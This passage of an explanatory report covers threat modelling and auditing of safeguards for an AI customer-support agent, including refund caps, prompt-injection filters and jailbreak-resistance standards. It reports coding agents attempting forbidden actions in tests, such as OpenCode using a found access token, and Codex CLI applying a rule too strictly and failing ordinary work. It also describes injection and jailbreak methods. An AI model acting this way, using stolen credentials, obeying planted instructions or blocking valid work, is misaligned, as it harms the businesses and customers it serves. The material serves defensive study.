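All of the percentages in the table are guesses, and a skeptic could reasonably object that multiplying them only produces another guess that looks more rigorous. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, who multiply likelihood and impact ratings, each from 1 to 5, acknowledge that their scores rely heavily on the analyst's judgment and that analysts may disagree. A score borrowed from a different flaw in a different system is also a guess when applied to this one, although Nagaraja and Bahsi defend borrowed scores on the ground that risk estimates would otherwise be "inherently vague".

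It is better to replace each guess with a range and check whether the decision changes. Suppose the team knows only that injected tickets cause 10% to 70% of the harm, with the other routes keeping their relative sizes, and that the filter stops 10% to 90% of those tickets. The filter could then remove 1% to 63% of all harm. If the cap might also work only half as well as the table assumes, it would remove 18% to 39%.

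These ranges overlap, so the team can't be sure which safeguard would prevent more harm. But the filter might be nearly worthless, while the cap is almost certainly useful. A shop that can deploy only one and wants to avoid a disaster should choose the cap. The filter would be a reasonable choice for a shop that already has good evidence that injection attacks are frequent and that the filter stops them.

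The ranges also help the team decide what to measure. With the shares in the table, the filter has to stop more than 93.5% of injected tickets to beat the cap. If injected tickets caused 70% of the harm, stopping about 55% of them would be enough. The choice between the filter and the cap therefore depends mostly on how common injected tickets are and how the filter performs against attackers who adapt. The team can learn about the first by reading a few months of old tickets, and about the second by paying someone to attack the filter. It doesn't need to determine whether stolen credentials cause 8% or 12% of the harm.

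The cap also allows a calculation that requires no likelihoods at all. If it works, the agent can't pay out more than $2,000 a day without an employee, whatever attackers do and however confused the model gets. If the shop checks its accounts every week, the most it can lose this way before somebody notices is $14,000. There is no equivalent limit for the filter, since a single doctored ticket that gets through could cost any amount. (The daily limit does create a new risk. Somebody could use it up every morning with small claims, and honest customers would then have to wait for an employee.)

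### Written rules and enforced gates

It would be easier to write "never refund more than $50" in the agent's instructions and rely on that alone. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026), an independent researcher, tested how well such written rules work for coding agents. Developers often put a file of rules in a project, written in a simple text format called Markdown, and treat it as a security control. Dhuri set out to compare such a file with a gate, a small program that blocks forbidden requests without using an AI model.

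Three agents took part in this portion of the study: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. Dhuri turned off their permission prompts and gave them tasks with four kinds of temptation:

- The approved way to finish a job is blocked, but a forbidden one is available.
- The agent's credential has expired, and a more powerful one is lying around near a destructive command.
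- A planted instruction tells the agent to send its access token to another address.
- A file recommends an invented software package that the job doesn't need.

Some runs had a one-page rules file, some had no file, and others had a neutral file of similar length with no rules to check.

Agents behind the gate attempted something forbidden in 5 of 90 steps (3 of the 45 without the rules file and 2 of the 45 with it). All five attempts came from OpenCode, and the gate blocked every request. The same kinds of request reached the test service in 7 of 45 runs with the neutral file and no gate, although the service refused them in 3 of those runs.

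These counts can't show whether the rules file made any difference. Dhuri had planned to run the agents with and without the file in the absence of a gate, but a mistake in the script applied the gate to all those runs except the package tests, which never had one. Each combination of file and temptation also had only 15 runs, fewer than the minimum of 20 that Dhuri had set in advance. Dhuri therefore recorded "no verdict" on all four temptations, which was right, since a difference of 3 against 2 could easily be chance.

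There was one hint that the file mattered. Without it, OpenCode found and used an access token in all five runs that offered one. With the file in place, no such token reached the service, although the gate had to block one attempt. Research that Dhuri cites also suggests that written rules can have a large effect. In one study, adding one sentence raised how often agents followed a project's actual code over outdated instructions from 4.2% to 91.4%. In another, agents complied with rules 67.0% of the time when the rules were only in the prompt and 88.3% when software outside the model checked them.

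Written rules can also have side effects. With the file, Codex CLI's score on Dhuri's hidden tests of ordinary coding work fell from 99.0% to 67.7%, because it applied one of the rules more strictly than Dhuri had intended. The other three agents' scores in that part of the study changed by less than 2.5 points. The shop could have a similar problem if it told its agent to be "careful with refunds", since one model might respond by asking for an order number and another by refusing half of all valid claims.

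A rule that works most of the time is fine for things like tone or the order of the agent's questions, but not for a payment limit, because a dishonest customer can keep trying until the rule fails. The shop should probably state the limit in a written rule, so that the agent doesn't promise customers refunds it can't make, and enforce the limit in code.

A gate stops only the requests on its list. If the shop caps refunds but forgets that the agent can also issue store credit, the cap doesn't limit store credit. It's safer to list what the agent may do and send everything else to an employee, because an action the shop forgot to list is then delayed instead of causing a loss.

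### Choosing what to contain

OWASP's list includes a principle called "least agency", which Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* summarizes as giving an agent only the minimum autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. To apply it, the shop can check whether a narrower version of each of the agent's tools would do the same job.

The database is the easiest case. A support agent rarely needs to search all customers, so the shop can replace the general query tool with one that looks up only the logged-in customer's records. This restriction, the record lock, follows the UK cyber agency's advice on limiting privileges. Even if an attacker takes full control of the model through a doctored ticket, they can retrieve only what they could have seen by logging in.

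Email is harder to restrict. The shop can limit which addresses the agent can write to without making it much less useful, but the text can still do damage, for instance if the agent promises a customer something the shop doesn't offer. The shop could allow the agent to send only prepared messages with a few blanks to fill in. That would prevent most false or fraudulent email, but the agent would be much less helpful with unusual problems, which often take employees the most time. It might make sense to allow free text for ordinary questions and require a prepared message for anything about money.

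The shop can also make refunds easier to undo by holding each one for a day before paying. An employee who notices fifty refunds to the same card can then cancel them all. Nobody can take back a leaked record, so it makes sense to have strict limits on records and accept more mistakes with small refunds.

Simple rules can't settle some decisions. When a customer writes that a parcel never arrived, a spending limit can't determine whether that's true. If the agent judges the claim, a well-written lie may succeed. The limit caps how much the shop can lose to each lie but doesn't make the lie less likely to succeed. For decisions like this, the shop still needs checks that depend on judgment, such as a model that compares the claim with the courier's records or an employee who reads a sample of approved claims.

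Containment therefore works best where a short rule can separate acceptable actions from harmful ones and the harm would be large or permanent. The shop should also count how many tickets the limits send to employees. If it's a tenth, the agent still saves most of the work, but if it's half, the shop may decide to accept more risk or that the job isn't suitable for an agent yet.

### Writing down assumptions and tests

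The calculation holds only under certain assumptions, and the team should write each one next to the safeguards that depend on it. The team should also test each assumption, and write down before the test what result would count as failure, so that a bad result is harder to explain away.

| Safeguard | Assumption | Test | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund cap | Every refund goes through the code that enforces the cap | Use the agent's key to request a refund directly from the payment company | Any payment |
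| Refund cap | The daily limit counts all customers together | Request 41 refunds of $50 from different test accounts in one day | The last refund goes through without an employee |
| Record lock | The agent can't reach other customers' records | From one test account, write tickets that ask about another account's orders | Any detail of those orders in a reply |
| Ticket filter | It stops 90% of injected tickets, even from people who adapt | Give a skilled tester two days, 20 attack goals and the filter's verdicts | The tester reaches more than two of the goals |
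| None yet | The agent makes a wrong refund on fewer than 1% of tickets | Replay 300 old tickets with known outcomes | Any wrong refund |

The last test requires a perfect score because, by the rule of thumb for zero failures, the true rate of wrong refunds could be as high as 1% even if the agent makes none in 300 tickets. One wrong refund wouldn't prove the rate is above 1%, but the shop could no longer rule that out and should test more tickets before relying on the figure.

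The first test in the table takes the least work and is possibly the most important. Developers often give an agent the payment company's key because it's the quickest way to get refunds working. Anyone who steals that key can bypass the cap. The shop can fix this by keeping the payment key in the code that enforces the cap and giving the agent a different key that can only submit requests to that code.

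## Auditing a threat model and the safeguards that rest on it

The shop's team wrote down its assumptions and tests before its support agent went live. Someone then has to check whether that work was any good, and check again as the product changes. An auditor has three questions to settle:

- Completeness: does the threat model include the routes that carry most of the harm?
- Aim: does each safeguard act on the threat the team assigned to it?
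- Strength: does it stop enough of that threat under real conditions?

These match the three numbers in the formula for how much harm a safeguard removes: the share of harm on each route ($w$), the share of events the safeguard sees ($s$) and the share of those events it stops ($c$).

### What evidence each question needs

Completeness is the hardest to judge, because nobody can list what everyone forgot. The students in the STRIDE experiments missed about two-thirds of the known threats, mostly without realizing it. One remedy is to have a second team write its own list without seeing the first. If the teams find $n_1$ and $n_2$ threats and $m$ appear on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is

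$$N \approx \frac{n_1 \, n_2}{m}$$

If one team lists 20 threats, the other lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 30 (20 × 15 / 10). The teams have found 25 between them, so about five are probably still missing. The formula assumes that the teams work independently, but people with similar training tend to overlook the same threats, which makes the estimate too low. Incident reports from similar products are another useful check.

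An auditor can often check with little effort whether a safeguard is applied where the threat arises. If a filter is supposed to screen the tickets an AI agent answers, the auditor can pick a random sample of answered tickets and look for each one in the filter's log. Any ticket without an entry was not screened.

The auditor has to repeat this wherever the product runs. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organization GovAI, recommends that developers report whether safeguards are adequate for each major deployment configuration, not once per model. For eleven months, Anthropic's biology classifiers didn't run on the platforms its contractors used, which is a good reason to report on each configuration separately.

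Evidence that a safeguard is strong has to come from tests in which attackers adapt to it. The tests have to target the setup that customers use, and the results have to be judged against a pass mark the team set beforehand.

### From five principles to a safety case

The AI Security Institute divides the evaluation of misuse safeguards into five steps. Developers state the requirement, describe the safeguards they plan to use, gather evidence that those safeguards are sufficient, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the reassessment plan justify deployment. The institute wants third parties to gather or assess some of the evidence and to criticize the final justification.

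These steps check the aim and strength of safeguards better than they check whether the threat model is complete. The institute suggests deriving requirements from a company's own safety framework or usage policy, so a threat missing from that document can easily be missing from the evaluation too.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through the last step for an imaginary AI assistant. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. This one concerns novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The argument runs as follows:

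1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that such a person would need answered.
2. A red team tries to get them answered. The developer records how many requests each member gets through and how much time they spend evading the safeguards.
3. The developer tests account bans separately. Red-teamers keep their accounts, but the developer adds the time that a real attacker would lose to each ban.
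4. An "uplift model" turns these times into an estimate of expected harm.
5. The developer releases the assistant only if the estimate is below a set threshold. Red-teaming then continues, and if the estimate climbs toward the threshold, the developer improves the safeguards or restricts access within a month.

The expected harm per year is

$$R = a D \int_0^\infty p(t) \, f(t) \, dt$$

where $a$ is the number of attempts per year, $D$ is the damage from a successful one, $p(t)$ is the chance of success for someone who invests time $t$, and $f(t)$ describes how long people are willing to keep trying. The assistant's contribution is $R$ with the safeguarded assistant minus $R$ with no assistant at all. Safeguards lower $p$ by using up the attacker's time.

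Suppose every novice gives up after 100 days, by which point 1% succeed without AI and 5% with an unguarded assistant. If evading the safeguards takes half of those days, the novice gets only as far as someone with 50 days and an unguarded assistant, say a 2% chance. The assistant then adds 1 percentage point instead of 4. But if somebody posts a universal jailbreak and the novice finds it in five days, the safeguards cost only those five days and remove almost none of the added risk. (The percentages are invented.)

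### Where the argument is weakest

Clymer and colleagues say that some of the model's assumptions are false, though developers can choose cautious values. One is that attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would with an unguarded assistant. Another is that attackers gain nothing from requests beyond a fixed number per day. A patient attacker might instead save up questions and ask them all on a day when a jailbreak works.

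Measurements of how long a jailbreak takes also go out of date. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. A newly discovered attack could reverse that improvement in a day.

Clymer and colleagues chose the one-month limit for repairs arbitrarily, then checked it with a simulation based on example inputs. In the simulation, the risk took three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, so repairs within a month were fast enough, but this holds only for slow threats. They concede that their case is hard to make where a few requests can cause serious harm, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open problem.

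Much of the evidence is just expert judgment, including the evidence that the red team's requests are representative and that the uplift model's inputs are cautious enough. The claim that the assistant can add serious risk in only one way rests on experts' reading of capability tests, so the whole case depends on whether the threat model is complete.

The weakest part may be the claim that the safeguards will stay in place. The example supports this claim with the developer's own procedures and the observation that no outsider seems likely to be able and motivated to remove the safeguards. But one of Anthropic's own settings, not an outsider, turned off the classifiers on its contractor platforms.

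Still, writing the argument down this way makes it much easier to challenge, because an auditor who disagrees can identify the claim they think is wrong and work out how much the risk estimate changes.

### FAR.AI's minimum standard

A full safety case takes a lot of work, and its conclusion may still be very uncertain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, late July 2026) proposes a more modest test, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under this standard, a developer's defenses should prevent any known or easily discovered jailbreak from a defined set from reliably getting usable help with hacking or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

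The set has 67 building blocks: 23 basic strategies, 21 additions such as a false claim of authority, 17 ways of disguising text, and 6 follow-up messages. They combine into more than 100 million possible attacks, so a developer can't pass just by blocking a published list.

A failure in FAR.AI's tests means that a developer lacks protections its competitors already use and have publicly described, but FAR.AI doesn't treat a pass as proof of security. A finding that a model fails is more reliable than a finding that it passes, because FAR.AI's automated graders missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks that human reviewers identified but wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the failed attempts.

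FAR.AI plans to add adaptive attacks, which cost more to run, in later versions. Version 1.0 tests models only in chat, without tools. The online shop would learn very little from a model passing, because it is worried that a stranger's ticket will turn the agent against the shop, not that a user will ask for help with weapons.

### A procedure for one product

For a single product, an auditor can work through six steps.

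1. Restate each safeguard's claim in five parts: actor, route, harm, conditions of use and measured effect.
2. Trace the claim to a route in the threat model, mark the step where the safeguard acts, and confirm from logs that events on that route reach it.
3. On a test copy, switch off one safeguard at a time and repeat the same attacks.
4. Attack with a list that neither the vendor nor the team has used before, then let a skilled person adapt.
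5. Sample real incidents, along with ordinary traffic that nobody flagged.
6. List the events that will reopen the threat model.

Switching safeguards off shows which ones stop the attacks. The attacks have to arrive at a realistic pace, or a rate limit can be wrongly credited with stopping jailbreaks, as happened at first in Maiorano's test.

The results of switching off one safeguard at a time can also mislead if two safeguards overlap. If two filters each stop the same 90 attacks out of 100, switching off either one changes nothing, and both look useless. Switching off both lets all 100 through. The auditor should therefore also test the product with each safeguard alone and with none.

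Attacks stay unfamiliar only if the people who hold them keep them secret, which is why Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* benchmarks use private questions. But outsiders can't check the quality of a secret test, so a second auditor should be able to inspect it.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends giving the red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the defenses, because a real attacker might put in far more effort. It also suggests keeping the red team separate from the people who build the safeguards, so that the two groups are less likely to share blind spots.

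Some successful attacks matter more than others. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to rate jailbreaks by the capability an attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak works and how easy it is to use. An auditor could grade findings similarly, though for the shop the obvious measure is money or records lost.

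The events that trigger a review of the threat model should be specific enough that nobody has to argue about whether one has happened. For the shop, these would include a new tool, a new kind of input, a change of AI model, a higher refund limit, a changed default setting and any incident on a route missing from the threat model's list. The shop should also schedule regular reviews, perhaps every six months, in case something changes without anyone noticing.

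### An audit entry for the ticket filter

Six months after launch, the audit entry for the shop's ticket filter might look like this. All the results are invented.

| Item | Finding |
|---|---|
| Vendor's claim | "Protects agents against prompt injection" |
| Restated claim | Outsiders who hide instructions in tickets, and adapt them, reach their goals 90% less often than without the filter |
| Route | Injected tickets, before the model reads them |
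| Coverage | The filter read the text of all 500 sampled tickets, but none of their 40 attachments |
| 100 unfamiliar attacks | 12 succeeded with the filter off, 2 with it on |
| Adaptive testers, 20 goals | 11 reached with the filter off, 7 with it on |
| Real traffic | No injections found in 300 tickets the filter had passed |
| Side effects | Blocked 6 of 600 genuine tickets |
| Verdict | Right threat, incomplete coverage, too weak against people who adapt |
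| Action | Stop the agent from opening attachments until the filter can read them; keep the filter but drop the 90% figure |
| Reopen if | The filter or model changes, tickets accept a new kind of content, or the agent gets a new tool |

The attachments are the most urgent finding. The shop had started accepting photos of damaged goods after launch, and nobody updated the diagram. Only 8% of tickets had an attachment, but an attacker who knew about the gap could include one in every ticket.

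Even without the vendor's filter, 88% of the unfamiliar attacks failed, because the model itself did not follow most of the hidden instructions. The vendor could still truthfully say that 98% failed with the filter on.

The shop had decided before the adaptive test that reaching more than two goals would count as failure, so seven is a clear failure. The drop from 11 goals to 7 is about 36%, and with only 20 goals it could be due to luck or a difference between the testers. The test is enough to reject the 90% claim, but not to show that the filter helps at all against people who adapt.

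With the refund cap and record lock on throughout, injected tickets accounted for 6 points of the shop's original expected harm. At 36% effectiveness, the filter would remove about 2.2 of those points instead of the 5.4 the team had hoped for.

The clean sample of real traffic is only mildly reassuring. Under the rule of thumb for zero events, up to 1% of the tickets that pass the filter could contain injections, which could mean up to 20 tickets a week if the shop gets 2,000.

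### Who should do the auditing

Developers have the best access for an audit because they can read logs, turn safeguards off and run thousands of attacks without getting banned. But they also chose the safeguards, and someone who missed a threat while designing a product will probably miss it again while auditing it.

Outsiders are less likely to share those blind spots and have less reason to go easy on the product. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) gives both as reasons for outside assessment. But outsiders often see only what a customer sees. They may also have trouble reporting what they find, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks. (Gleave runs FAR.AI, so this is partly a complaint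 from experience.)

Paid testers can get more access, but their incentives depend on how the client pays them. A firm that earns a flat fee and hopes for repeat business has a reason to be lenient, as the payment-card scans suggest. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the developer pays large sums for successful attacks and hires red-teamers with no other stake, such as shares in the company. That rewards effort, but it may also encourage testers to pursue the attacks that pay best instead of the most harmful ones.

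The developer and an outsider can split the work. The outsider can write the second list of threats from a description of the product. The developer can run the switch-off tests while the outsider chooses the attacks and watches. Someone who had no part in building the defense should run the adaptive attack. At a small company, a colleague from another team and a tester hired for two days could fill the outsider's role.

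### What the law requires

The legal duties to test or audit apply mainly to companies that develop the most powerful models, not to businesses like the shop.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of models that pose systemic risks to keep them safe and secure. According to Georgetown University's CSET, these are currently models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Act is vague about what providers must do. The Act's preamble, as quoted by The Decoder, mentions adversarial testing through "internal or independent external testing", which would let a company test its own models.

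Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" in addition to the company's own, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. An encyclopedia entry, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists exemptions for models that are "similarly safe" to one that already complies and for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator. Companies that sign should also update their safety frameworks after incidents or significant changes, as *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes.

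Illinois has the strictest law in the United States. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and a year later it begins requiring frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to undergo annual audits by an independent third party, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Another law firm, Cooley (2026), reports that auditors must not have specified conflicts of interest and that developers must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. Neither California nor New York requires such audits.

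California has started to regulate AI auditors. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes two laws, signed in September 2026, that provide for audit standards and a state registry. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* adds that unregistered firms may not offer AI audits, and that Virginia has ordered a study of how to license auditors. The coalition supports these measures and testified for the California ones.

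Other measures are still proposals. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) reports on the Assure Act, which would also extend the state's AI rules to more companies. Several bills in Congress would regulate frontier AI, but none had become law by early December 2026.

### Can an audit become security theater?

A skeptic could say that all this adds another certificate that reassures people without protecting them, and the Illinois audit is open to this objection. It mainly checks whether a developer has complied with the law, which requires the developer to write and follow its own safety framework. An auditor could confirm that a company followed its framework even if the framework omits an important threat. The developer also hires the auditor. Cooley advises companies to review the role of legal privilege in their audits because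 the findings could become evidence against them, and lawyers with that worry may prefer vague reports.

The science of evaluating AI systems is also immature. The Center for Democracy and Technology calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. When the UK government set up what is now the AI Security Institute, it didn't intend the institute's evaluations as verdicts on whether a system is safe, according to the trade association techUK (2024).

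A pass is stronger evidence of adequate safeguards when the audit fails more of the inadequate products. Suppose half of all products have adequate safeguards and all of those pass. If 80% of the inadequate products also pass, a product that passes has a 56% chance of being adequate, only slightly above the 50% chance before the audit. If 20% of them pass, the chance rises to 83%. When an auditor has never failed a client, a buyer has no way to tell whether the audits are lenient or the clients were all excellent.

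Buyers and regulators can test auditors by giving them systems with known flaws, as Rahaman and colleagues did when they ordered scans of a shop full of deliberate flaws. The online shop could plant flaws in a test copy without telling the auditor, for example by sending some tickets past the filter or letting the agent issue store credit outside the refund cap. If the auditor finds three of ten planted flaws, it has probably missed many real ones. Finding all ten would be encouraging, but people tend to plant flaws they already know about, so the test may not show whether the auditor can find threats that nobody thought to include in the threat model.
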